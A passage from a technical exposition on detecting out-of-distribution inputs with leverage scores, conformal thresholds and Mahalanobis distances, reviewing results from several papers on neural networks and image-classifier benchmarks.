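Ordinary inputs change over time. Patients get older, and a shop's customers buy different things in December. If the held-out inputs all date from the summer, the December ones are not exchangeable with them, and the alarm may go off at a rate far above α. For prediction intervals, Fadnavis notes that weighting the held-out examples restores the guarantee if the ratio of the new input density to the old one is known. In practice, that ratio has to be estimated from recent inputs.

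Inputs that arrive together are often related. If 1% of machines have an unusual but harmless setting, the long-run false-alarm rate may be 1%, but each of those machines will trigger an alarm at every reading.

False alarms also accumulate over repeated checks, even when each check is valid. Xue and colleagues point out that m independent checks, each with a false-alarm rate of α, produce at least one false alarm with probability 1 − (1−α)ᵐ. At α = 1%, that is 63% for 100 checks. They studied running several detectors on the same input, where five detectors at 5% each would wrongly flag an ordinary input 23% of the time. Their method sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and flags the input if, for some k, the k-th smallest is at most kα/m. They proved that this keeps the false-alarm rate below α if the detectors' scores are independent.

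Reference data also become outdated when the model is retrained. If the new training set includes the old held-out inputs, their leverages shrink, and ordinary new inputs look unusual by comparison.

Updating the reference set can make the threshold too low or too high. If an operator replaces the set every month with the inputs that did not trigger an alarm, each update at α = 1% removes the top 1% of ordinary scores and lowers the next threshold. After ten updates, about 10% of ordinary inputs score above the threshold. Keeping every input avoids this, but it lets OOD inputs into the reference set. If they make up 2% of the set and have the highest scores, a 1% threshold falls in the middle of them, and the alarm misses half of such inputs from then on. An operator can avoid both problems by having someone review at least a sample of the flagged inputs before they join the reference set.

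### When OOD inputs are rare

Even with an accurate threshold, most alarms can be false. For example, a detector might screen 100,000 inputs, catching 80% of the OOD inputs and raising false alarms on 1% of the rest.

| OOD inputs among 100,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 900 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 990 | 45% |
| 100 | 80 | 999 | 7% |
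| 10 | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

If one input in a thousand is OOD, reviewers will look at about 13 alarms for each true one. FPR95 is measured at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which would mean about 5,000 false alarms per 100,000 inputs. A detector with a good FPR95 can therefore be unusable when OOD inputs are rare.

Starting from the number of cases people can review is often more practical. If they can handle 200 false alarms per 100,000 inputs, α has to be 0.2%, which requires at least 499 held-out inputs. A stricter threshold will also miss more OOD inputs.

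Counting alarms over a batch can detect a widespread change that single alarms can't establish. With α = 1%, a day of 1,000 independent ordinary inputs produces 10 alarms on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. A day with 30 alarms is strong evidence that something has changed, although many of the flagged inputs may still be ordinary.

### Wider intervals instead of an alarm

One can also use leverage without a cutoff, by widening the prediction interval as leverage rises. Fadnavis tested this with conformal prediction, which applies the ranking argument to prediction errors. Conformal prediction needs held-out examples with known outcomes, unlike an input-only alarm. For a 90% interval and 500 held-out examples, the standard version sorts the absolute errors and uses the 451st smallest as the margin on either side of every prediction. If the examples are exchangeable, at least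 90% of the intervals contain the outcome on average.

The margin is the same for every input, so the intervals tend to be too narrow at high leverage and too wide at low leverage. To correct this, Fadnavis divides each held-out error by √(1+h), where h is the leverage, before sorting, then multiplies the resulting margin by √(1+h) at the new input. This scaling matches how the error grows in a linear model. The guarantee on average coverage still holds even if the model is wrong.

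The simulations used 300 training rows, 500 held-out examples and, by default, 30 Gaussian variables. The measure of success was the coverage gap, the difference in how often the interval contained the outcome for low- and high-leverage inputs. Across 200 repetitions, the gap fell from 4.5 to 0.1 percentage points with constant noise. With noise that grew with leverage, it fell from 2.7 to 1.3 points.

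The constant-noise result is probably too good. A supplementary test with the same stated settings but only 20 repetitions found a fall from 3.9 to 3.5 points. The paper is unclear about whether the main result used 30 variables or 90. The F distribution above implies that standard intervals should have a gap between the top and bottom tenths of inputs by leverage of about 1.6 points with 30 variables and about 3.2 with 90. The correction should therefore have some gap to remove, but less than 4.5 points.

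Leverage alone helped much less on real data. The following table gives results for four kinds of 90% interval on the CPU Activity dataset (8,192 rows and 21 variables), averaged over ten repetitions.

| Method | Coverage gap | Average width |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard intervals | 0.189 | 21.7 |
| Leverage only | 0.188 | 21.7 |
| Learned noise estimate only | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Leverage and learned noise estimate | 0.075 | 21.1 |

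Nearly all of the improvement came from the noise estimate, a model trained to predict the size of the errors. A fifth method, which learned the ends of the interval directly, did better than the other four, with a gap of 0.048 and an average width of 11.8.

Fadnavis recommends the leverage correction when the standard deviation of the leverages is larger than their mean. On CPU Activity, the standard deviation was about three times the mean, yet the correction had almost no effect. With 21 variables and thousands of rows, the average leverage is below 0.01, so √(1+h) is close to 1 for most inputs even if h varies a lot relative to its mean. The ratio of columns to rows is a better guide. In simulations with 300 training rows, the correction left the gap at just under 4 points with 15 variables, but cut it from 12.4 to 3.3 points with 270 variables.

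## Extending leverage to models that learn their features

In linear regression, the design matrix holds the variables that the coefficients multiply. A neural network has no single matrix of this kind, because it passes each input through several layers of weights and training adjusts all of them. Computing leverage for a network therefore requires choosing what each row of the matrix should contain. The main options are the raw input, the features that reach the last layer, and the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights.

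### Three design matrices

A network with one output has the form f(x) = wᵀφ(x), where φ(x) holds the features that the earlier layers compute from the input, plus a 1 for the constant, and w holds the weights of the final linear layer.

Input leverage is the score from the previous sections, computed on the raw variables. It does not depend on the network, so it is the same for every model trained on the same inputs.

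Last-layer leverage puts the features in place of the variables. If Φ has one row φ(xᵢ)ᵀ for each training input, the score is

φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹φ(x).

Gradient leverage involves every weight in the network. Let g(x) be the vector of derivatives of f(x) with respect to the weights, taken at their values after training. Let Z have one row g(xᵢ)ᵀ for each training input. Statisticians call Z the Jacobian matrix. The score is

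g(x)ᵀ(ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹g(x).

In both formulas, λ is the ridge constant, which can be zero if the inverse exists without it. Using g(x) makes sense because a small change δ in the weights changes the output by about g(x)ᵀδ, so close to the fitted weights the network acts like a linear model with g(x) as its variables.

The costs are very different. The table assumes a network with 20 inputs, 512 features and 10 million weights.

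| Score | Columns | Numbers in the inverse | Extra work per new input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input leverage | 21 | 441 | A few hundred multiplications |
| Last-layer leverage | 513 | 263,169 | About 263,000 multiplications |
| Gradient leverage | 10 million | 10¹⁴ | A backward pass and about 10¹⁴ multiplications |

Last-layer leverage takes little extra compute because the network already computes the features to make a prediction. Storing the inverse matrix for gradient leverage would take about 400 terabytes, so large networks need approximations. Fadnavis recommends last-layer leverage for neural networks and gradient leverage for other differentiable models.

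The derivative of f(x) with respect to w is φ(x), so the columns of Φ are also columns of Z. Adding columns to a design matrix never lowers a leverage score. With the same λ, gradient leverage is therefore at least as high as last-layer leverage for every input. Input leverage can be higher or lower than either.

When a network has more weights than training examples, a second formula for gradient leverage is cheaper. Let K = ZZᵀ, which has one row and one column per training example, and let k(x) = Zg(x). Then gradient leverage equals

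[‖g(x)‖² − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x)] / λ.

This is called the kernel form because it needs only inner products between gradients, which a kernel function supplies. With 50,000 training examples, K takes about 10 gigabytes instead of 400 terabytes. The time for an exact calculation still grows with the cube of the number of examples. *On Fast Leverage Score Sampling and Optimal Learning* (Rudi, Calandriello and colleagues, 2018) reduces that time by estimating the scores from a small subset of the data. The method starts with a large λ, for which a few random examples are enough, and lowers it in steps, using each round's scores to pick the next subset. Its accuracy guarantee covers training rows.

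Fadnavis gives the kernel form as k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x), which is only the term that should be subtracted from k(x, x). As an alarm, this expression would fail on the most novel inputs. In the earlier example of two sensors that always agreed in training, the reading (3, −3) has an inner product of zero with every training row, so Fadnavis's expression scores it 0, while its ridge leverage at λ = 1 is 18.

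### A feature that levels off

Whether an extreme input triggers an alarm can depend on whether leverage is computed from the matrix of inputs or the matrix of last-layer features. Suppose the model is a + b·tanh(x) and its 100 training inputs are evenly spaced from −1.98 to 1.98. The squared inputs sum to 133.3, and the squared values of tanh(x) sum to 51.8. At x = 50, input leverage is 0.01 + 2,500/133.3 = 18.8. Last-layer leverage is only 0.01 + 1/51.8 = 0.029, because tanh(x) levels off at 1 for large x.

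For gradient leverage, suppose training also fitted the scale c in a + b·tanh(cx) and gave c = 1. The derivative with respect to c adds a third column, b·x(1 − tanh²x).

| x | Input leverage | Last-layer leverage | Gradient leverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 18.8 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| *3p/n threshold* | *0.06* | *0.06* | *0.09* |

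Input leverage is more than 300 times its threshold at x = 50, while last-layer leverage is half its threshold. Gradient leverage is just above its threshold, but like last-layer leverage it has levelled off, so an input of a million would get the same score as an input of 50.

Ranking the new input among held-out ones, as in the previous section, would trigger an alarm in this example. The last-layer score at x = 50 is 0.0293, and no input on [−2, 2] scores above 0.0279. But the margin is so small that one more feature removes it. If we add a normally distributed feature unrelated to tanh(x), and the new input is one standard deviation from that feature's mean, about 18% of ordinary inputs score higher than the input with x = 50.

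The low score is right if the outcome does level off, because the prediction at x = 50 is then about as reliable as one at x = 2. But suppose the true curve follows tanh(x) up to x = 2 and then continues in a straight line at its slope there, 0.07. At x = 50 the true value is 4.4 and the model predicts 1.0. Last-layer leverage assumes that the outcome levels off, and the training data can't be used to check this because the two curves are identical on the training range.

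Rivals and Personnaz (2000), in *Construction of confidence intervals for neural networks based on least squares estimation*, found the same behaviour in trained networks. They modelled a mechanical property of a material from two measurements of its structure, using 69 examples and a network with two hidden neurons. In one corner of the input range, the estimated standard deviation of the fitted value was larger than that of the noise, which correctly indicates a lack of data. Another large region also had very few examples, yet the estimate there was "surprisingly rather small". The network's output was almost flat in that region, so most weights had little effect on it.

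A simulation in the same paper shows that such a low variance estimate can be accurate and still mislead. Rivals and Personnaz fitted a two-neuron network to 30 noisy points from a wavy curve. Across half of the input range, the network's output was flat and missed the waves. They estimated the actual variance by retraining on 1,000 simulated datasets, and the gradient formula gave a similar value. The confidence intervals were still poor in that half because the error came from misfit, which the variance doesn't include.

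### Features fitted to the same labels

The derivation of σ²h(x) assumes that the design matrix is fixed and only the outcomes are random. Learned features violate this assumption because training fits them to the same outcomes, so different label noise would have produced different features.

In the tanh example, last-layer leverage gives the fitted value at x = 50 a standard deviation of √0.029 × σ = 0.17σ. This is correct if the scale c was fixed in advance. If c was learned from the labels, error in c also affects the height at which the curve levels off, and gradient leverage gives 0.32σ. Treating c as fixed when it was learned therefore understates the standard deviation by nearly half.

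The problem can be much worse with more flexible features. Suppose the labels are pure noise and a network memorizes them, so that one of its features equals the label on every training row. The last layer then fits perfectly, and the estimate of σ is zero. If that feature and a constant are the only columns, the average last-layer leverage is still 2/n, as in a regression on any other single variable, so we can't tell from the leverage or the estimate of σ that the model has learned nothing.

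Gradient leverage accounts for feature learning only to a linear approximation. It replaces the curved set of outputs the network could produce with the tangent plane at the fitted weights. Rivals and Personnaz tested this on simulated data where the network had exactly the right form. With 50 examples and 7 weights, the formula's estimate closely matched the variance across 10,000 retrained networks. With 30 examples and a single steep tanh neuron, the estimate was too high, partly because the fitted slope was 6.6 instead of the true 5.

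They also say the method requires a network family that contains a good approximation of the true function, training that reaches the lowest possible error, and many more examples than weights. They advise against early stopping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) because both bias the fit. Both techniques are standard today, so a modern network rarely meets the method's conditions.

### Leverages above 1

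For a training row in a linear model, two definitions of leverage coincide. It is a diagonal entry of the hat matrix, and it is also the rate at which the row's fitted value responds to its own outcome. In a nonlinear model they can differ. SAS's *Measures of Nonlinearity and Diagnostics*, a page of a statistics manual, calls the first "tangential leverage" and the second "Jacobian leverage". Tangential leverage is the gradient leverage of a training row with λ = 0. Jacobian leverage also takes account of curvature:

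g(xᵢ)ᵀ(ZᵀZ + C)⁻¹g(xᵢ), where C = r₁F₁ + … + rₙFₙ.

Here rₖ is the fitted value minus the outcome for row k, and Fₖ is the matrix of second derivatives of f(xₖ) with respect to the weights.

St Laurent and Cook (1992), in *Leverage and superleverage in nonlinear regression*, showed that a training row's leverage can exceed 1 in a nonlinear model, which is impossible in a linear one. They called this superleverage. For example, suppose we fit the wave cos(x − θ), whose height is known to be 1, to two measurements, at x = 0 and x = π/2. The model predicts cos θ and sin θ. If the outcomes are 0.5 and 0, the best shift is θ = 0, with fitted values 1 and 0. If the second outcome then rises from 0 to 0.01, the best shift and the second fitted value both become 0.02. The fitted value has moved twice as far as the outcome, so the leverage is 2.

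If the first outcome had been 2 instead of 0.5, the second fitted value would have risen by only 0.005, so its leverage would have been 0.5. The fitted shift and the gradients are the same in both cases, so the tangential leverage is 1 in both. The sensitivity of a nonlinear fit therefore depends on the outcomes in a way that gradient leverage does not measure.

According to SAS, the two leverages are identical only if the model fits the data exactly or is intrinsically linear, meaning that its set of possible outputs is flat. A network with near-zero training error therefore has a small curvature term, but the same near-perfect fit makes the residuals useless for estimating σ.

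### The dispute over validating networks with leverages

In the early 2000s, two research groups disagreed about whether leverages can show that a neural network is sound. Monari and Dreyfus (2002), in *Local Overfitting Control via Leverages*, proposed selecting networks by the leverages of their training rows. They argued that a row with leverage close to 1 affects the fit too much, so a good network should have small errors and fairly even leverages. As in linear regression, they could estimate the error on a row left out of training by dividing its residual by 1 minus its leverage, without retraining the network.

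Monari and Dreyfus also wanted to discard any network with redundant weights, meaning that some column of Z is a linear combination of the others. In one test, they trained a network with four hidden neurons on 50 noisy points from sin(x)/x, starting from 500 different sets of weights. Training ended at many different solutions, and about 70% of them had redundant weights, including the one with the lowest training error. To detect such networks, they suggested checking whether the computed leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the number of weights, as they should.

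Rivals and Personnaz (2004), in *Jacobian conditioning analysis for model validation*, replied that this check can pass when the network is unusable for confidence intervals. Their counterexample used 50 points from another wavy curve. They preferred to check the condition number of Z, which is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. Each singular value measures how much the gradients vary along one direction. Calculating (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ squares this ratio, so in double-precision arithmetic the inverse becomes unreliable when the condition number exceeds about 10⁸.

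| Hidden neurons | Condition number | Largest training leverage | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 670 | 0.85 | 0.0108 |
| 2 | 840 | 0.86 | 0.0069 |
| 3 | 2.1 billion | 0.88 | 0.0048 |
| 4 | 9.0 billion | 0.9999998 | 0.0044 |

All four networks passed the leverage check, with sums correct to within a ten-millionth. But for the network with three hidden neurons, the computed inverse times ZᵀZ differed from the identity matrix by more than 2 in some entries. That network's largest leverage was almost the same as that of the sound two-neuron network. Oussar, Monari and Dreyfus (2004) responded in the same journal with *Reply to the Comments on "Local Overfitting Control via Leverages"*.

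The counterexample is convincing on the numerical point. It doesn't show that the larger networks predict badly, since they had the lowest test errors. It also doesn't refute the use of leverages to find overfitted rows. In the four-neuron network, two of the four rows with leverage above 0.5 were ones Rivals and Personnaz themselves identified as overfitted.

The condition number matters even more for new inputs. A training row's leverage can be calculated without dividing by the small singular values, but a new input's score requires that division. In the three-neuron network, if a new input's gradient is as long as a typical training gradient and one-millionth of that length lies along the weakest direction, that component adds at least 88,000 to the leverage. Rounding errors would then trigger the alarm. In a network with more weights than training examples, ZᵀZ has no inverse, so λ must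 be positive, and the scores depend on λ as they did for the two sensors.

### The Bayesian version

Researchers studying uncertainty in neural networks often calculate these scores under another name. In a Bayesian model, the weights have a prior distribution before training and a posterior distribution after it. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the fitted weights, with a covariance determined by the curvature of the training loss.

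Suppose the features are fixed, the noise has variance σ², and each last-layer weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance σ²/λ. With squared-error loss, the posterior covariance of w is then exactly

σ²(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹,

so the posterior variance of the fitted value is σ² times last-layer leverage. This gives λ a meaning, as the noise variance divided by the prior variance of a weight. It doesn't change the ranking of inputs. In the tanh example, a last-layer Laplace approximation would be as confident at x = 50 as last-layer leverage is.

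In a classifier, the curvature also depends on the predicted probabilities. For two classes, each training row has weight q(1 − q) in the matrix, where q is its predicted probability. The weight is 0.25 at q = 0.5 and 0.0099 at q = 0.99. If a classifier is very confident on nearly all its training rows, those rows add little to the matrix, and λ largely determines the scores.

Applying the Laplace approximation to all the weights gives gradient leverage, provided we drop the curvature term C. Rivals and Personnaz compared versions with and without that term on a single tanh neuron and found very similar variances, so they saw no reason to compute the second derivatives. The Laplace approximation is doubtful for large networks, though. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) points out that it requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction around the fitted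 weights. In real networks, some changes to the weights don't change the output, so the loss is flat in those directions. The paper uses the Laplace formulas only for geometric intuition.

The variance is useful as an alarm only if the posterior covariance is computed from the training inputs. *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (2026) compared a last-layer weight covariance computed from the posterior formula with one learned freely to make the predictive distribution fit better. It tested how well each distinguished ordinary inputs from foreign ones: one collection of sentences from news text, faces from photos of objects and animals, and red wines from white. The posterior version reached AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.95. The freely learned covariance gave better predictions on ordinary data, but its AUROCs were only 0.58 to 0.74. When training can adjust the covariance to fit the labels, the covariance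 need not reflect where the training inputs were.

### When the linear theory still holds

The linear formulas remain valid for last-layer leverage if the features don't depend on the labels used to fit the last layer. An operator can ensure this by freezing the earlier layers of a network trained on other data and fitting a new last layer to fresh examples. They can also split the data, train the whole network on one part, and refit only the last layer on the other. Either way, the features can be treated as fixed variables. The linear model's other assumptions must still hold, including linearity in those features.

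Freezing the features makes the variance formula valid, but it doesn't restore information that the features discard. *CLAPS* (2025), which scales prediction intervals by the last-layer Laplace variance, tested this on two kinds of OOD inputs. Both were far from the training data in the raw variables, but only one was also far in the features. For the other kind, prediction error rose substantially while the last-layer variance stayed modest. The modest variance was partly built into the test, which required those inputs to have ordinary features. The rise in error matters more because it shows that predictions can be badly wrong even for inputs with ordinary features.

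Using several last layers instead of one doesn't avoid the problem. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) studied sets of linear layers that share one frozen set of features and treat disagreement between their predictions as uncertainty. Whether this improved OOD detection depended on the quality of the features. If two inputs have the same features, each layer gives both the same prediction, so adding layers can't distinguish them. The same limit applies to a common type of detector for image classifiers, which measures the Mahalanobis distance from an input's features to the nearest class mean.

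Very wide networks are the second case in which the theory holds. As the layers get wider, each weight moves less during training, and in the infinite-width limit the gradients g(x) keep the values they had before training. Z is then independent of the labels, and the network is a linear model in its gradients.

Networks of ordinary size can be far from this limit. In *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026) compared the effective dimension of the gradients before and after training. The effective dimension counts the directions in which the gradients vary, giving less weight to directions where the variation is small compared with λ. In simulations with clustered inputs, it was well below its initial value after training, even with 100 clusters. Training had concentrated the gradients in fewer directions, so a leverage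 score based on the initial gradients would describe a different model from the one in use.

Kharel and colleagues also proved a bound on the variance that doesn't require the gradients to stay fixed. For normal noise and any fixed input x,

Var f(x) ≤ σ² × the average of g(x)ᵀA⁻¹ZᵀZA⁻¹g(x), where A = ZᵀZ + C + nλI.

The average is over repeated draws of the noise, with retraining each time. For a linear model with λ = 0, the right-hand side is exactly σ²h(x), so the bound extends the original formula to nonlinear models. But it assumes that the fitted weights change smoothly as the labels change, without jumping from one solution to another. This is a strong assumption, since the 500 training runs of Monari and Dreyfus ended at many different solutions. The bound also covers only variance, and in the tanh example a small variance at x = 50 is compatible with an error of 3.4.

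### Polynomials as a fixed alternative

Adding powers and products of the raw variables to the design matrix also gives a nonlinear score, without learned features. These columns don't depend on the labels, so the matrix stays fixed. With all terms up to degree d, n times the leverage is the Christoffel–Darboux kernel of the training data, evaluated at x. The kernel's reciprocal is the Christoffel function. *Perturbations of Christoffel-Darboux Kernels. I* (Beckermann, Putinar and colleagues, 2019) shows that for degree 1 the kernel is 1 plus the squared Mahalanobis distance, so higher degrees extend that distance to curved shapes.

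This helps with the empty space between clusters, where ordinary leverage is lowest. Suppose 50 training inputs come from a normal distribution with mean −3 and 50 from one with mean 3, both with standard deviation 0.5. At x = 0, six standard deviations from either centre, degree-1 leverage is about 0.01, compared with 0.02 at x = 3. Adding x² as a column raises the leverage at x = 0 to 0.10, above the 3p/n threshold of 0.09, and leaves it at 0.02 at x = 3.

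*Sorting out typicality with the inverse moment matrix SOS polynomial* (2016) explains why a high score indicates an unusual input. Let P be the polynomial of degree at most d that has the smallest average square over the training data while equaling 1 at the new input x. That average is 1/(n·h(x)). If n·h(x) is 100, the average of P² is 0.01, so at most 1% of the training inputs can have |P| as large as its value at x, which is 1. This argument needs no assumption about the distribution, and it also applies to ordinary leverage, where P is a linear function.

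Raising the polynomial degree makes the boundary sharper. According to *Cost Trade-offs in Matrix Inversion Updates for Streaming Outlier Detection* (2026), the kernel grows at least exponentially with the degree outside the region the data occupy, and at most like a power of the degree inside it. Polynomials also don't level off as tanh does, so in the earlier example with training inputs on [−2, 2], degree-3 leverage at x = 50 is about 107 million.

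The growth result applies to the underlying distribution. But Beckermann and colleagues warn that with a finite sample, a high enough polynomial degree makes every training point look like an outlier, so the number of points must be much larger than the number of polynomial terms. *The empirical Christoffel function with applications in data analysis* (2017) gives a rule for choosing the threshold so that the flagged region converges to the true region outside the distribution as the sample grows.

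Some evidence suggests that the method works on real data with few variables. *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function* (2019) tested it on 3,772 thyroid records, 93 of them from patients with an overactive thyroid, and computed the score from normal cases only. The method compared well with kernel density estimates, which score an input by how many training points lie near it, and it depended less on the choice of settings.

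The number of columns limits the method to small problems. With 5 variables, all terms up to degree 4 make 126 columns, but with 20 variables they make 10,626. Reducing the inputs to a few variables would keep the matrix small, but the score would miss any change in the variables left out.

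## Benchmark tests on the learned features of image classifiers

Researchers have tested last-layer leverage and its close relatives mostly on image classifiers, under the name Mahalanobis distance. In the standard test, they run the training images through a trained classifier, record the features that reach the last layer, and compute the means and covariance of those features. They then score held-out images from the training collection, which count as ordinary, and images from a different collection, which count as OOD. AUROC and FPR95 measure how well the scores separate the two sets.

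The main large benchmark uses ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes, as the in-distribution data. Its OOD images come from two "near-OOD" collections, NINCO and SSB-Hard, whose images resemble ImageNet's, and three "far-OOD" collections, iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and Textures. Older tests use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photos in 10 and 100 classes.

### Three scores and their relation to leverage

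Let z be an image's last-layer features without the constant, and let μ₀ and Σ₀ be the mean and covariance (with divisor n) of these features over all n training images. Let μₖ be the mean of class k, and let Σ be the covariance of the features around their own class means, pooled over all classes. The three common scores are as follows.

- **Marginal:** M₀ = (z − μ₀)ᵀΣ₀⁻¹(z − μ₀), which ignores the classes.
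- **Class-wise:** the smallest value over all classes of Mₖ = (z − μₖ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μₖ).
- **Relative:** the smallest value over all classes of Mₖ − M₀.

The marginal score is last-layer leverage on another scale: with λ = 0, the leverage is (1 + M₀)/n.

The class-wise score is also a leverage, but for a design matrix that replaces the constant column with one column per class, set to 1 for images of that class and 0 for the rest. Centring the features on their class means splits the matrix into blocks, as before, and the leverage of an image assigned to class k is 1/nₖ + Mₖ/n, where nₖ is the number of images in the class. If all classes are the same size, choosing the class with the lowest leverage gives the class-wise score.

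The relative score is a difference of two distances, so it can be negative. To see how the three scores differ, suppose two equally large classes have means (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and within each class the two features are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. Pooling the classes raises the variance of the first feature to 10 and leaves the second at 1.

| Features of the new image | Marginal | Class-wise | Relative |
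| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 0), a class mean | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| (0, 0), between the classes | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| (3, 3) | 9.9 | 9 | −0.9 |
| (9, 0) | 8.1 | 36 | 27.9 |

The marginal score is lowest in the gap between the classes, the same weakness that input leverage has with separate clusters. The relative score is the same at (3, 3) as at a class mean. The two classes don't differ on the second feature, so that feature adds the same amount to both distances and cancels out.

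### The original detector and how it was tuned

Lee et al. (2018) introduced the class-wise score for neural networks in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They started from the known result that if the features of each class follow a normal distribution and all classes share one covariance matrix, the class probabilities have the same form as the output of a standard classifier. From this they concluded that a trained classifier's features might follow such distributions. The inference isn't strictly valid, but assigning images to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the network's own output.

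They also added input preprocessing, which changes every pixel by a small amount to bring the image closer to its nearest class before scoring it. A second addition computes the score at several layers of the network and takes a weighted sum. The table shows the effect of each addition for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house-number photos from the SVHN dataset as the OOD images. ODIN is an earlier detector based on the classifier's output probabilities.

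| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest class probability | 0.899 | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 0.967 | 13.5% |
| Class-wise score, last layer only | 0.939 | 45.5% |
| With preprocessing | 0.983 | 7.7% |
| With several layers | 0.984 | 8.6% |
| With both | 0.991 | 3.6% |

The plain distance did worse than ODIN, so the full method's lead comes from the additions. But both additions have settings to tune, and Lee and colleagues tuned them on 1,000 images from each pair of ordinary and OOD collections. An operator rarely has examples of the OOD inputs that a deployed model will receive.

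As a substitute, they tuned on adversarial images, which are ordinary images altered slightly to fool the classifier. This worked in some cases and failed in others. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, FPR95 on the LSUN collection of scenes stayed at 2.8%. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, FPR95 rose from 9.1% to 43.4% on LSUN and from 8.1% to 58.1% on SVHN.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tested the detector on OOD images from a different dataset than the one used to tune it. With the same type of network and CIFAR-100, the detector's AUROC on LSUN was 0.982 when it was tuned on LSUN, but 0.434, worse than guessing, when it was tuned on SVHN. The marginal version's AUROC fell less, from 0.984 to 0.767. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) dropped the tuned layer weights because of this kind of bias, and most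 later work uses only the last layer.

### Which directions carry the signal

Kamoi and Kobayashi doubted that classes share a covariance matrix, and asked why the score worked anyway. Their analysis uses the same sum over directions that explained the missing inverse earlier. If λⱼ is the variance of the features along direction j and lⱼ is the image's deviation from the mean along it, then

M = l₁²/λ₁ + … + l_d²/λ_d.

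A deviation of length 1 adds 0.25 to the score in a direction with variance 4, and 100 in a direction with variance 0.01. The score therefore gives the most weight to the directions in which the training images vary least. Averaged over the training images, each direction contributes exactly 1, however small its variance. With 512 features, the nine directions with the largest variance contribute less than 2% of the average score.

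In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the top nine of 512 feature directions held about 70% of the variance and almost all the information about the classes. A simple classifier reached 94.1% accuracy using only those nine, as high as with all 512. Using only the other 503, it reached 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. For detecting SVHN images, however, the other 503 worked better than the top nine.

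| Score on last-layer features | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Class-wise, all 512 directions | 0.939 |
| Class-wise, top 9 only | 0.881 |
| Class-wise, other 503 only | 0.941 |
| Marginal, all 512 directions | 0.939 |
| Straight-line distance from the mean | 0.893 |

Last-layer leverage, which is equivalent to the marginal score, did as well in these tests as the class-wise score. The score rose mainly because of changes in features that the classifier hardly uses to choose between classes, so a high score is good evidence that an image is unusual but weaker evidence about its label.

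Kamoi and Kobayashi combined ODIN with the distance because ODIN uses the output probabilities and the distance mostly uses other information. When tuned on SVHN and tested on LSUN, the combination raised the marginal score's AUROC from 0.881 to 0.969 for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 0.767 to 0.564 for one trained on CIFAR-100.

Low-variance directions can also make the signal harder to detect. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) used CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data and CIFAR-10, which has similar photos but different classes, as the OOD data. The OOD images were clearly farther out along the 120 highest-variance directions. Along the rest, the two sets had similar distances, so those directions added noise to the total.

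This noise can hide a clear shift, as in the earlier calculation with 2,000 variables. Suppose that features are normally distributed in 1,000 directions and an OOD image is shifted by 3 standard deviations in one of them. The squared deviation in that direction alone would give an AUROC of 0.97, but the sum of squared deviations over all 1,000 directions gives about 0.56.

Ren and colleagues proposed the relative score to remove this noise. It amounts to comparing the likelihood of the features under one class's normal distribution with their likelihood under a single distribution for all the data. Directions in which the classes don't differ contribute about the same to both, as in the (3, 3) example. For a network trained on CIFAR-100 alone, the relative score raised the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.810, only slightly above the 0.801 of the highest class probability.

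The network's training mattered more than the choice of score. Using a vision transformer pretrained on other images, Ren and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.672 with the class-wise score and 0.799 with the relative one. After they trained it further on CIFAR-100, the AUROCs rose to 0.944 and 0.931, and the relative score no longer did better.

More training doesn't always help, though. On a benchmark of genomic sequences, the class-wise AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.53 between training steps 50,000 and 500,000, while the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative score improved along with accuracy and ended at 0.69.

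Kamoi and Kobayashi would keep the low-variance directions, while Ren and colleagues would cancel them. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) recomputed FPR95 with only the first or only the last K directions and found networks that suited each approach. Some networks came close to their best result with a few high-variance directions. Others needed most of the directions, and one ViT did best with mainly the low-variance ones.

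### What feature length does to the covariance

A shared covariance matrix also fails if some classes have much longer feature vectors than others. Müller and Hein (2025) found this in *Mahalanobis++* when they compared two ImageNet classifiers on NINCO. A SwinV2 network with 87.1% accuracy had an FPR95 of 58.2%, while a ViT with 84.5% accuracy had 31.3%. In the SwinV2 network, feature lengths varied far more, both between and within classes, than they would under the normal distributions that the score assumes. The ViT's "augreg" training recipe produced lengths close to what those distributions predict.

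Suppose that one class has features of length 10 and another has features of length 40, and that in some direction at right angles to both class means, each class's standard deviation is 10% of its feature length. The standard deviations are then 1 and 4, and the pooled variance is 8.5. An OOD image that lies 5 units from the first class mean in this direction is 5 of that class's standard deviations away, but it adds only 25/8.5 = 2.9 to the score. An image of the second class that lies 5 units from its own mean in this direction is ordinary for that class but adds the same amount, so no threshold can separate the two images.

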